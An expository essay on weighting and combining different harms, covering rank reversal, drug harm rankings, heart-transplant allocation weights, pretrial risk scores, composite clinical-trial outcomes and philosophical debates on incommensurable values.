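Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published this objection, known as rank reversal, in 1983. Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a reversal can be legitimate because a copy makes an option less scarce, and scarcity can affect its value. A standard example is a shopper who prefers one hat until she sees a second one like it, then buys a different hat to look distinctive. Raimo Hämäläinen and Ahti Salo objected in 1997 that there was no evidence that the method's reversals match the ones people make.

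The scarcity defence works for hats but not for flood plans, because the city will build only one plan and a duplicate entry adds no information about floods or the city's priorities. Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the best plan's score instead of by the total. Plan A then stays first with or without the copy. A new plan that beats the current best on some harm can still change the order of the others, much as Plan D did under the weighted sum.

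### The ranking of drug harms

David Nutt, a British psychiatrist, advised the UK government on drugs until the Home Secretary sacked him in 2009 over his views on how harmful different drugs are. He then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop in which the committee's members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown.

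The committee set the weights as well as the scores. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (2018) describes a scale on which the most harmful drug for each criterion scored 100 and a harmless one would score 0. The experts then compared the harms scored at 100 across criteria to judge how much each criterion mattered, a form of swing weighting. Harm to users received 46% of the total weight and harm to others received 54%. Alcohol had the highest overall score with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

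Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argued that no single score could tell a government which drugs to ban. They also found that the committee had scored drugs inconsistently, mostly measuring harm to users per person but harm to others across the whole country. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB scored 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. Each drug had received 37 points for harm to users, so the number of users hardly counted.

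Their broader objection was that governments choose between policies, while the score compares substances. Alcohol's 72 points aren't a prediction of what would happen if the government banned it, and a ban could create new harms, as Prohibition did in the United States. Decisions about different drugs also affect each other. A rule that banned every drug above 50 points would ban crack and allow powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack.

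Caulkins and colleagues also questioned the weighted sum. They argued that a substance that causes dependence but no other harm is of little concern, and so is a poison that nobody wants to take. A substance that is both addictive and poisonous can be a disaster, but a sum can't represent that interaction. They added that the weights are value judgements, and that the public has no reason to assume scientists share its values. They proposed a table with a column for each type of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for current law and one for the proposed change.

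Nutt replied in an article titled "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), a copy of the publisher's press release, he was defending his 2007 ranking. He accepted that it was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He also pointed out that every drug law already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale by assigning the drug to a class, so politicians are used to such estimates. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, took his side because existing policy took no account of evidence. Caulkins and colleagues answered that any difficulty the public has with several dimensions is "a hurdle to overcome".

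Nutt is right that a legal class implies some weighing of harms, and an explicit score at least lets people inspect that weighing. But his reply doesn't address the comparison of tobacco with GHB, which no change of weights would fix, or the difference between a drug's harm and a policy's effect. Nutt and Phillips later helped address the second point. In *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* (2018), experts used multi-criteria analysis to compare ways of regulating alcohol and cannabis rather than the drugs themselves.

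The older kind of ranking is still in use. Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) reports that 17 experts ranked only one drug from the strictest US legal category, heroin, among the five most harmful. Four of the five drugs they ranked least harmful were also in that category. Caulkins and colleagues had warned against treating such a mismatch as proof of bad policy, because one purpose of a ban is to keep a drug's total harm low.

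### Whose weights they are

Nutt's committee had experts both estimate the harms and decide how much each one matters, two jobs that the Government Analysis Function keeps separate. The experts' weights may have had little effect on the order of the drugs. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* compares harm ratings by drug users and by addiction specialists, and applying weights from a panel of European experts barely changed either group's ranking. This result doesn't show how weights from voters, rather than experts, would affect the rankings.

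The US transplant network ranks patients waiting for lungs by a composite score, a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency and distance from the donor, and it is considering the same system for hearts. It invited the public to help set the weights, using the analytic hierarchy process to collect their views. Participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and said which was more important "if all else is considered equal". The question gave no range for either attribute, so it has the same fault as "deaths count for half".

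Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked respondents about the results of the whole system instead. Each question showed two possible sets of yearly results, with each outcome in its own units. In one, the second option had 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list and 2,447 more years of life gained, but 95 fewer transplants. Respondents chose an option or said it was too close to call. Each answer ruled out the weights that would have implied a different choice, and the program selected the next pair to narrow down the remaining weights. This took about 40 questions per person.

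The researchers averaged the weights of 26 respondents and trained a program to allocate hearts to maximise the resulting score. They simulated the program on US records from April to December 2019. They compared it with current policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life-years.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Largest-gain rule | Trained program |
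|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

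By the respondents' average weights, current policy scored 66% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, and the trained program scored 95%. The program did better than current policy on everything except distance, so the case against current policy hardly depends on those weights. But the choice between the program and the largest-gain rule does depend on them, because the program gives up about a tenth of a life-year per donor, and a few transplants within the first year, to raise the transplant rates of both disadvantaged groups. Someone who cared only about life-years would choose the largest-gain rule.

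The weights behind that choice came from 26 members of academic communities, who cannot speak for the patients on the waiting list or for the public. They also disagreed with each other. The average weight on biologically disadvantaged patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people cared far more about this outcome than the average suggests. Each person's own weights predicted 76% of the answers to ten further questions. Some of the misses may be careless answers, and others may reflect priorities that a weighted sum can't express.

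The developers also made value choices. They chose the six outcomes with advice from clinicians, and they decided to average the respondents' weights instead of, for example, taking the median or giving patients' answers more weight. Respondents could explain their answers in writing, and 13 did. The researchers gave these explanations to language models to test whether the models could predict people's choices better than the weighted sum. The best model predicted 79% of choices correctly, compared with 82% for the sum, so the researchers kept the sum and used none of the written explanations in the program's objective.

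## Counting different harms as one event

The respondents in the heart-transplant study could weigh six outcomes against each other because the researchers had kept them separate. Many risk tools instead use a composite outcome, which counts as having occurred if any one of several different events occurs. Users of these tools can't weigh the harms against each other, because the developers combined them before anyone had discussed how much each should count.

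American bail hearings provide the best-documented examples. A judge has to decide whether a person charged with a crime can go home until the trial, and worries that the person will miss court or commit another crime in the meantime. To build a tool for this decision, developers look up what happened to past defendants and give each of them a label:

y = 1 if the person missed court or had a new arrest, and y = 0 if neither happened

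Some pretrial risk tools predict a single outcome that covers both missing a hearing and committing a new crime. Their developers choose the facts, such as prior convictions or unemployment, that best predict this outcome. Someone who overslept on the day of a hearing gets the same label as someone who robbed a shop, so the tool treats the two events as equally bad.

### Two defendants with the same score

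Suppose a tool assesses two defendants, Adams and Brown, each of whom might miss court or be arrested again, but not both.

| | Missed court | New arrest | Either event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| Brown | 4% | 28% | 32% |

Adams and Brown both score 32%, and that score may be accurate for both. But if a text-message reminder prevents a third of missed court dates, it cuts Adams's total risk from 32% to 22% and Brown's only to about 31%. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, from a US initiative that helps courts use risk tools, reports that reminders improve court appearance, but that studies of pretrial monitoring have not found that it reduces arrests. The court therefore has a cheap way to reduce Adams's main risk and no equally good way to reduce Brown's.

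Adding the two probabilities gives a missed court date and a new arrest equal weight. If a city considered a new arrest five times as bad as a missed court date, Adams would score 30 + 5 × 2 = 40 and Brown would score 4 + 5 × 28 = 144. A judge who sees only the combined 32% can't calculate these scores.

When the events can happen to the same person, the formula becomes:

P(either) = P(missed court) + P(new arrest) − P(both)

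The last term prevents double counting but also means a defendant who does both counts as no worse than a defendant who does only one.

### How the most common event takes over

Virginia's risk tool pools three events, one of which is a technical violation (breaking a condition of supervised release). It gives each person 0 to 14 points for eight risk factors and converts the points into six risk levels. Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2019) tested the tool on 11,269 people released from jail in Palm Beach County, Florida, in *Validation of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument–Revised*.

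Of these defendants, 13.5% "failed" in one of the three ways. More than half of the failures were technical violations, and only 13% were new arrests. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

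| Outcome | Share of defendants | AUC of the tool's risk level | AUC with factors reweighted for that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical violation | 7.2% | 0.630 | 0.644 |
| Missed court | 4.6% | 0.560 | 0.699 |
| New arrest | 1.8% | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Any of the three | 13.5% | 0.611 | 0.645 |

The risk level was best at predicting technical violations, the most common and arguably the mildest of the three events. It was barely better than chance at predicting missed court dates. One reason is that the same factor can raise the odds of one event and lower the odds of another. A felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud adds three points to the score, more than any other factor. With the other factors held equal, people with such a charge had 1.8 times the odds of a technical violation and 1.5 times the odds of a new arrest, but only about half the odds of missing court. A judge who is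 worried about missed court dates therefore sees a charge raise the scores of people who are more likely to appear.

Reweighting the eight factors for missed court alone raised the AUC from 0.560 to 0.699. Some of that gain comes from fitting the weights to local data and testing them on the same people. But reweighting for the pooled outcome had the same advantage and raised the AUC only from 0.611 to 0.645, so pooling probably explains most of the difference. Separate weights hardly helped for new arrests, but only about 200 people in the sample had one, which is not many cases to learn from.

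Copp and colleagues suggest considering separate estimates for the three events. They also question whether technical violations belong in the score, since only supervised defendants can commit them.

### Why the law separates flight from danger

Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, argues that judges must assess flight risk and danger separately, so the tools that advise them must do so too. Under federal law, the government must prove danger by "clear and convincing evidence", while several courts have accepted proof that flight is more likely than not. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that danger can justify detention only in certain serious cases, such as those involving violence. A serious risk of flight can justify detention in any case.

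In 1986 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Himler, whom prosecutors had charged with crimes involving false identity documents. The lower court had ordered him detained because he might flee and was a danger to the community. The appeals court held that danger could not justify detaining him, because his charge was not on the statute's list. If Brown faced the same charge, only his 4% risk of missing court could count towards detention, but the judge would see a single score of 32%.

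Flight and danger also call for different remedies. Taking away a defendant's passport makes flight harder, while an order to stay away from a victim addresses danger. In most states, defendants lose their bail money if they miss court but not if they commit a new crime, so Gouldin considers it illogical to set higher bail because a defendant is dangerous.

She also argues that merging the risks leads judges to overestimate both, because fear of a notorious violent crime can distort a judge's view of how likely the defendant is to flee. This argument is weaker than the legal one because it relies on general research into how judges and other people make decisions, rather than on a comparison of judges who saw one score with judges who saw two.

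Gouldin's legal argument has less support in some states. California's statute makes public safety the "primary consideration" in setting bail. In Connecticut, according to the Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), judges who set a financial condition must consider whether the defendant will threaten anyone's safety. She accepts that a judge may consider both risks together when both are lawful grounds for detention. Even then, the judge needs to know which risk is large to choose a suitable condition of release.

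### Two scores and a flag

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed, scores the risks separately. Gouldin reports that the foundation had criticised the federal and Virginia tools for weighting missing court and reoffending equally. According to the *PSA Scoring App*, the current version gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest, and may flag an elevated risk of a violent arrest.

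Separate scores let the developers use different facts for each event. A missed court date more than two years ago counts towards the score for missing court but not the one for a new arrest. The defendant's age counts towards the new-arrest score but not the score for missing court. Age also counts towards the violence flag if the current charge is violent.

The PSA's outcomes still combine unlike events. "Failure to appear" covers both a person who leaves the country and one who forgets a hearing, though Gouldin warns that they pose different threats. "New arrest" covers everything from shoplifting to murder. According to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, officials in King County, Washington, wanted finer categories, so the developers of the county's tool divided new offences further, for example into felonies and violent offences.

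Finer categories are harder to predict because the events in them are rarer. Few defendants commit a violent crime while awaiting trial. The Urban Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment in Connecticut* (2019) therefore urges caution with any violence flag, since even the highest-risk group will almost certainly contain many more people without a violent arrest than with one.

### The advice to Connecticut

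Connecticut asked the Urban Institute, a research organization, whether it should replace its single score with two. The state's Point Scale added and subtracted points for 14 items, including the charge, marital status, education and past missed court dates. A total of zero or more favored release without money bail, and a negative total favored a financial bond. The Virginia and Ohio tools also gave a single score.

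The Urban Institute recommended testing separate models for missed court dates and arrests but doubted that Connecticut should switch to them. It acknowledged that separate scores give a "more nuanced picture". But many of the same facts predict both outcomes, so one score can perform well. A single score also makes it easier to define what a court should do at each risk level and to check whether judges follow the recommendation. The state's judges and bail staff had used one score for years, and the institute thought the benefits of switching were unlikely to justify the difficulty of retraining them unless separate models predicted much better.

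It set two conditions for separate scores. The scores should improve prediction overall, and the agency should be willing and able to supervise people differently when one risk is high and the other is low.

The second condition is sensible. If Connecticut would treat Adams and Brown identically whatever it knew about them, a second score would add work without changing any decision. The first condition leaves out part of the value of separate scores. The 32% was already accurate for both defendants, so better prediction would not show that one needs a reminder and the other doesn't. Experiments can test the concern about ease of use, since it is about how people read scores.

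Connecticut's tool can still give very different people the same points. In January 2026, it weighted three prior convictions and a pending charge the same as a missed court date, according to Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial Working Group Minutes* (2026). Elsewhere, the state separates the risk of missing court from the risk of new crime. Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial Working Group Summary Report* (2026) says the two lawful purposes of detention before trial are to prevent dangerous or criminal conduct and to reduce the risk of "willful failure to appear", which excludes defendants who forgot. Connecticut Judicial Branch's *Pretrial Services* (2023) reports the rates of missed court and new arrests in separate charts.

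The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial Working Group Minutes* (2025) list three possible standard measures: rearrests for safety-related crimes, prosecutions for failure to appear, and days in detention. Days in detention are a harm to the defendant. A composite of missed court dates and new arrests leaves them out, so by that measure alone the best policy would be to detain everyone.

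### How a matrix merges the scores again

A judge with two scores still has to make one decision. Courts that use the PSA therefore combine the scores in a matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. APPR recommends that every jurisdiction that uses the PSA create its own matrix, which the scoring software can include.

The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines a missed-court score and an arrest score into one of five risk levels, and a violence flag raises the level by one. People with missed-court scores anywhere from 2 to 5 can be placed at level 4. A person who will probably come to court but has a high arrest score can get the same level as a person with a lower arrest score who often misses court. The recommendation for both is two meetings and two phone calls a month, plus the text reminders that everyone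 gets.

The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, shows the probabilities next to the scores. Its Level 2 includes some people with an 85% chance of appearing in court and others with a 69% chance.

Each box in such a grid reflects a value judgment. Moving one box down and one box to the left means a higher risk of missing court and a lower risk of arrest. If the level stays the same, the officials have treated the two changes as roughly equal. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that these grids "embody crucial moral judgments" but get little public debate. They want judges, defenders, prosecutors, people returning from incarceration and the general public to help design the grids.

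Merging the risks in a matrix is still better than merging them in the label that trains the model, because local officials choose the trade-off instead of letting it depend on which event is most common. They can change a box without building a new tool, and the judge can still see the two scores behind the level. But the scores help only if somebody uses them. For example, a court could use the missed-court score to decide who gets extra help with attending hearings, and consider stay-away orders separately, instead of giving everyone at Level 4 the same package.

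Both approaches remain in use. Virginia developed one of the oldest single-score tools, but in 2024 five communities there were preparing to pilot the PSA, according to Prince William County's *The County’s Criminal Justice Services to Launch New Public Safety Assessment Tool* (2024).

### Death and hospital visits in clinical trials

Medical researchers have argued for decades about composite outcomes, which count different harms as the same event. In heart drug trials, the event is often death, a heart attack or a hospital admission, whichever the patient has first.

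The main reason is sample size. The number of events a trial needs depends on the hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events with the new drug divided by the rate with the old one. For two equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard approximation is:

events needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

If the new drug cuts the event rate by a fifth (a hazard ratio of 0.8), the trial needs about 630 events. If 5% of patients die during the trial, counting only deaths would require about 12,600 patients. If 20% have at least one of the pooled events, counting those would require only about 3,150. A smaller trial costs less and gives an answer sooner.

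This saving depends on the drug reducing the pooled events as much as it reduces deaths, which it often doesn't. Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 cardiovascular trials in the *BMJ* in 2007. On average, treatments reduced the risk of death by 8% and the risk of the events that matter least to patients by 33%. Of the 84 composite outcomes with full data on their components, 54% combined events that differed at least moderately both in importance and in how much the treatment affected them.

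Readers can then mistake fewer hospital visits for fewer deaths. In another *BMJ* paper, Cordoba and colleagues examined 40 trials from 2008 and judged that 28 had pooled events of unequal importance. The composite result was statistically significant in 16 trials, and the abstracts of 11 of those wrongly implied that the treatment had also improved the most important component.

Pocock and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2012, the win ratio, which ranks the events by importance. In one version, researchers compare every patient on the new drug with every patient on the old one. They look at death first, and the patient who lives longer wins. If death doesn't settle the comparison, they look at the next event, such as hospital admission. The win ratio is the new drug's wins divided by its losses, so a ratio above 1 means the new drug did better.

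Ranking the events within each pair doesn't stop the common event from dominating the total. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group:

| | Died | Survived, but went to hospital | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 6 | 10 | 84 |
| Old drug | 5 | 20 | 75 |

Comparing each patient on the new drug with each patient in the other group gives 10,000 pairs. For simplicity, a pair counts as a tie if both patients had the same result. On deaths, the new drug wins 5 × 94 = 470 pairs and loses 6 × 95 = 570. Among the pairs tied on deaths, it wins 84 × 20 = 1,680 on hospital admissions and loses 10 × 75 = 750. The win ratio is 2,150 / 1,320, or about 1.63, which favors the new drug even though more of its patients died. The simple composite also favors the new drug, with 16 events against 25.

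One extra death among 100 patients could easily be chance, but the same proportions in a much larger trial would give the same win ratio. Doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about whether ten fewer hospital admissions per 100 patients are worth one more death. They need the wins and losses for each event to weigh that trade-off, because a ratio of 1.63 doesn't show the extra death.

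## Whether some harms have no common measure

Some philosophers argue that certain trade-offs have no right answer because the options are incommensurable. For example, two doctors who disagree about whether ten fewer hospital admissions are worth one more death may both be wrong to assume that one of them is right. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". It can mean that two harms lack a common unit, that it is wrong to put a price on some goods, or that two options are not equally good but neither is better. Only the last meaning implies that no correct total exists.

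### No common unit, no ranking and no price

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Greek mathematicians discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that the diagonal is still longer than the side. Similarly, harms without a common unit can still be ranked. A plan that kills a thousand people to save one hectare is clearly bad, even without an exchange rate between lives and hectares.

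Strict priority, which the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", also gives a ranking without an exchange rate. If deaths come first, the city can rank its three flood plans by the number of deaths. An advisor could then number the plans in the correct order, but the gaps between the numbers wouldn't measure how much better one plan is than another.

People can also refuse to put a price on something and still rank it. A woman might be insulted by an offer of cash to end a friendship, but she can object to the offer and still have no doubt that the friendship matters more to her than the cash.

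If neither of two plans is better and they are not equally good, comparing their total scores will always give the wrong answer, because either one total is higher or the two are equal.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that such pairs exist starts by slightly improving one option. In 1958 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the argument famous in 1986. Under his test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some other option "is better than one but is not better than the other".

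Raz describes a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make the legal career better, but it does not seem to.

The city can run the same test on Plans A and B. Suppose the threatened wetland is the last breeding ground of a species of bird. The mayor has read every forecast and cannot judge that either plan is better. Engineers then redesign Plan A as Plan A+, which destroys 395 hectares instead of 400.

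1. Plan A is not better than Plan B, and Plan B is not better than Plan A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good either.

Premise 2 is safe because A+ spares five more hectares and is otherwise identical to A. Premise 3 relies on the mayor's sense that five hectares out of 400 don't settle the choice. The conclusion follows because anything better than A must also be better than anything exactly as good as A. So if A and B were equally good, the extra five hectares would make A+ better than B.

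Premise 1 is the easiest to reject. A resident may think that four lives and 800 homes plainly outweigh 350 hectares of wetland, rare birds included. She would then judge Plan A better and reject the argument at its first premise. Even if the premises are true, they show only that these two plans are incommensurable, not that deaths and wetland are incommensurable at every level. If one plan caused 500 deaths, the choice would be easy.

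No single score can match the mayor's judgements. If A and B have different scores, one of them ranks higher, which contradicts premise 1. If they have the same score, A+ ranks above B, which contradicts premise 3. For example, weights of 0.30 on deaths, 0.29 on households and 0.41 on wetland give A and B the same harm score, 0.41. On the same scales, A+ has a lower harm score, 0.404, so it ranks above B.

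### Five explanations of the mayor's difficulty

Raz accepts the mayor's judgements. He thinks the plans are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, so it would be rational to choose either.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that nothing is incomparable and that people overlook a way of comparing things, which she calls parity. Mozart and Michelangelo, for instance, are on a par in creativity, because neither is more creative and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Her argument for parity uses a chain of small steps. Imagine versions of Plan A with 11 deaths, 12 deaths and so on. The version with 1,000 deaths is clearly worse than Plan B, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable. If we work back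 one death at a time, each version must therefore be comparable with Plan B, including the original Plan A.

Luke Elson and others have objected to this chain. It resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. A principle that seems true at each step can still fail over many steps.

John Broome thinks the word "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, and Plan A may likewise be neither clearly better than Plan B nor clearly not better. Broome also argues that this vagueness rules out incommensurability, based on the principle that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B.

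Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample to Broome's principle. Workers are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so by the principle the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze plus the crown is heavier than the statue. Together these results imply that only some of the crown belongs to the statue, which is absurd. The vagueness explanation does not need Broome's principle, however. It also needs no new kind of relation, because everyone already accepts that words are vague.

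On a fourth view, the mayor doesn't know which plan is better. The philosopher Donald Regan held that, of any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. The comparison may be too complicated for anyone to complete.

According to Wlodek Rabinowicz, one plan is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two plans are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz 2021) adds degrees to this account. The larger the share of permissible rankings that put plan A above plan B, the closer A comes to being better than B.

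Suppose that every set of weights on the three flood harms is permissible and that all of them count equally. Plan A beats B under 64.3% of the weights, and A+ beats B under 64.7%. The five hectares raise the share slightly, but neither version is better than B, because many permissible weights still favour B. The 64.3% is the share of weights that favour A, not the probability that A is right, and it would change if the city excluded some weights as unreasonable.

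The five accounts call for different reports from an advisor:

| Account | Is Plan A better than Plan B? | What the advisor could report |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No, and they are not comparable in any other way | Neither plan is better, and no further analysis will rank them |
| Parity | No, but they are comparable | The plans are on a par, so the city can commit to either |
| Vagueness | Neither definitely yes nor definitely no | A wins on some ways of making "better" precise, and B wins on others |
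| Ignorance | There is an answer, but nobody knows it | A best guess, with a warning about how weak it is |
| Permissible rankings | No, because people may prefer either | Which priorities favour A and which favour B |

On all of these accounts, an advisor that simply said Plan A is better would be claiming more than it knows. The ignorance account is the only one on which there is clearly a correct total to estimate. The advisor would write much the same report on the vagueness account as on the permissible-rankings account, so it can often write a useful report without settling the philosophical dispute.

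### The case that everything can be ranked

Dorr and colleagues argue that the small-improvement argument must contain a mistake. They defend a principle they call Comparability. Applied to "good", it means that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other.

One argument against incomparability draws on how people reason. Almost anyone told that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" would infer that Kyle's paper is better. If the two papers could be incomparable, that inference would be invalid, because Taylor's paper could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. The inference seems just as natural for beauty, admiration and other qualities that have several dimensions.

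Another argument starts from the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good. Imagine a long series of versions of Plan A, from terrible to excellent, each of which spares slightly more than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a version that isn't good is followed by one that is. Someone who accepts the small-improvement argument should expect some version of Plan B to be incomparable with both. But any version of Plan B is comparable with at least one of them, because if it is good, it is better than the version of A that isn't good, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the version of A that is.

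A defender of incomparability could reply that two incomparable options are always either both good or both not good. Dorr and colleagues find this arbitrary, since the trade-offs are just as hard near the line between good and not good as elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", each of which would need its own line. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments that use this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable options.

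Dorr and colleagues trace the mayor's difficulty to vagueness. When people say of a borderline case, "He's not bald, but he's not not bald either", they mean that he is not definitely one or the other. Likewise, they think the mayor should say only that neither plan is definitely better. They also point out that people often call things equal without meaning it exactly. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one more class of teaching experience would then have put one candidate ahead.

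Their evidence about "better" is impressive, but it would not give the mayor a ranking she could use. They compare the idea that there is a single correct way to weigh several dimensions to the idea that one cent could separate a good career from one that isn't good. If the correct weighting is that exact, a correct total may exist, but no advisor could show that its own total was correct.

### Trading down one step at a time

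A separate objection is that people who can't rank their options may trade themselves into a worse position. Suppose the city has adopted A+, which destroys 395 hectares. A developer proposes switching to Plan B, and the council agrees because B is not worse than A+. A year later someone proposes the original Plan A, and the council agrees again because A is not worse than B. The city now has a plan identical to A+ except that it destroys 400 hectares. If it then pays for a redesign to get A+ back, it has spent money to end up where it started. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump.

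One reply is that constant switching defeats the purpose of the options. A flood plan protects nobody until someone carries it out, and a career rarely succeeds if the person keeps changing it. This reply is weaker when switching is easy, such as when the plans are still on paper.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome replies that choosing B over A+ also means choosing B over anything worse than A+. The council should therefore refuse Plan A unless it now rejects its earlier decision. Chang thinks that choosing between options on a par can create a new reason to stick with the choice. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still act rationally over a sequence of choices.

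These replies work because the council doesn't have to make the trades. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every trade in the cycle, while the council merely has no reason to refuse. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

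The danger is greater if nobody remembers the earlier choices. An advisor that compares only the current plan with the latest proposal could correctly report at each step that neither is better, and still help the city end up with a plan worse than one it had already given up. The advisor could prevent this by keeping a list of the plans the city has given up and warning when a new proposal is worse than one of them.

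### Choosing between uncertain plans

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a different problem, about gambles between prizes that a person can't rank. Suppose the city must sign a construction contract before it surveys the ground. The survey is equally likely to find rock or clay, and the type of ground determines what the contractor can build. B+ is a version of Plan B that destroys 45 hectares instead of 50.

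| | Rock (50%) | Clay (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contract | Plan A | Plan B |
| Improved contract | Plan B+ | Plan A+ |

The improved contract seems the obvious choice because it gives the city the same chances of better versions of the same plans. But if the survey finds rock, the city gets B+ instead of A, and if it finds clay, the city gets A+ instead of B. B+ is not better than A, and A+ is not better than B. The mayor knows in advance that, whatever the survey finds, she won't think the improved contract gave her a better plan, so it is unclear why she must prefer it now.

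Hare argues that she should "take the sugar", meaning the small improvement. Francis and Gustafsson agree, pointing out that people shouldn't always adopt the attitudes they know they will have later. Suppose one bet pays a bonus if a coin lands heads, and another pays the same bonus if it lands tails. Anyone offered the two bets knows she will prefer one of them after the toss, but she should be indifferent before it.

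They also compare gambles one consideration at a time. Both contracts average 12 deaths and 500 displaced households, but the plain contract destroys an average of 225 hectares of wetland and the improved one 220. The improved contract is better on wetland and no worse on anything else, so the city can choose it without an exchange rate between the harms.

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a puzzle in which comparing averages is more controversial. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She can't rank her present collection against one with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles, or against one with four more marbles and two fewer matchsticks. A coin toss between these two trades looks like a good bet, because on average it would give her one more marble and one more matchstick. Yet she prefers neither possible result to what she already has. Lederman at first found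 it obvious that she need not want the bet, but then showed that standard principles of rational choice imply that she should.

Francis and Gustafsson accept that a gamble can be better or worse than a sure thing even if none of its possible results is better or worse than that sure thing. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who cares only about total pay and vacation should take the fixed offer, even if she can't rank it against either of the other packages.

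The dispute affects separate reports as well as scores. If a contract is equally likely to lead to 10 deaths and 100 displaced households or to 14 deaths and 900, an advisor that reports only the averages, 12 deaths and 500 displaced households, avoids weighing deaths against homes but describes a result that can't happen. Mayors need to see the deaths and displacements for each possible result, whether or not they think the averages should decide the matter.

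### What a choice reveals

Economists often object that this question makes no practical difference, because the city has to choose and its choice will reveal an exchange rate. If it builds Plan A, it gives up 350 hectares to save four lives and 800 homes. On this view, an advisor that refuses to state a rate only hides the one the city will use.

A single choice reveals much less than a rate. Plan A beats plan B under 64.3% of all possible weights, so choosing A would rule out only the other 35.7%, and only if the city chose A because it judged A to be better.

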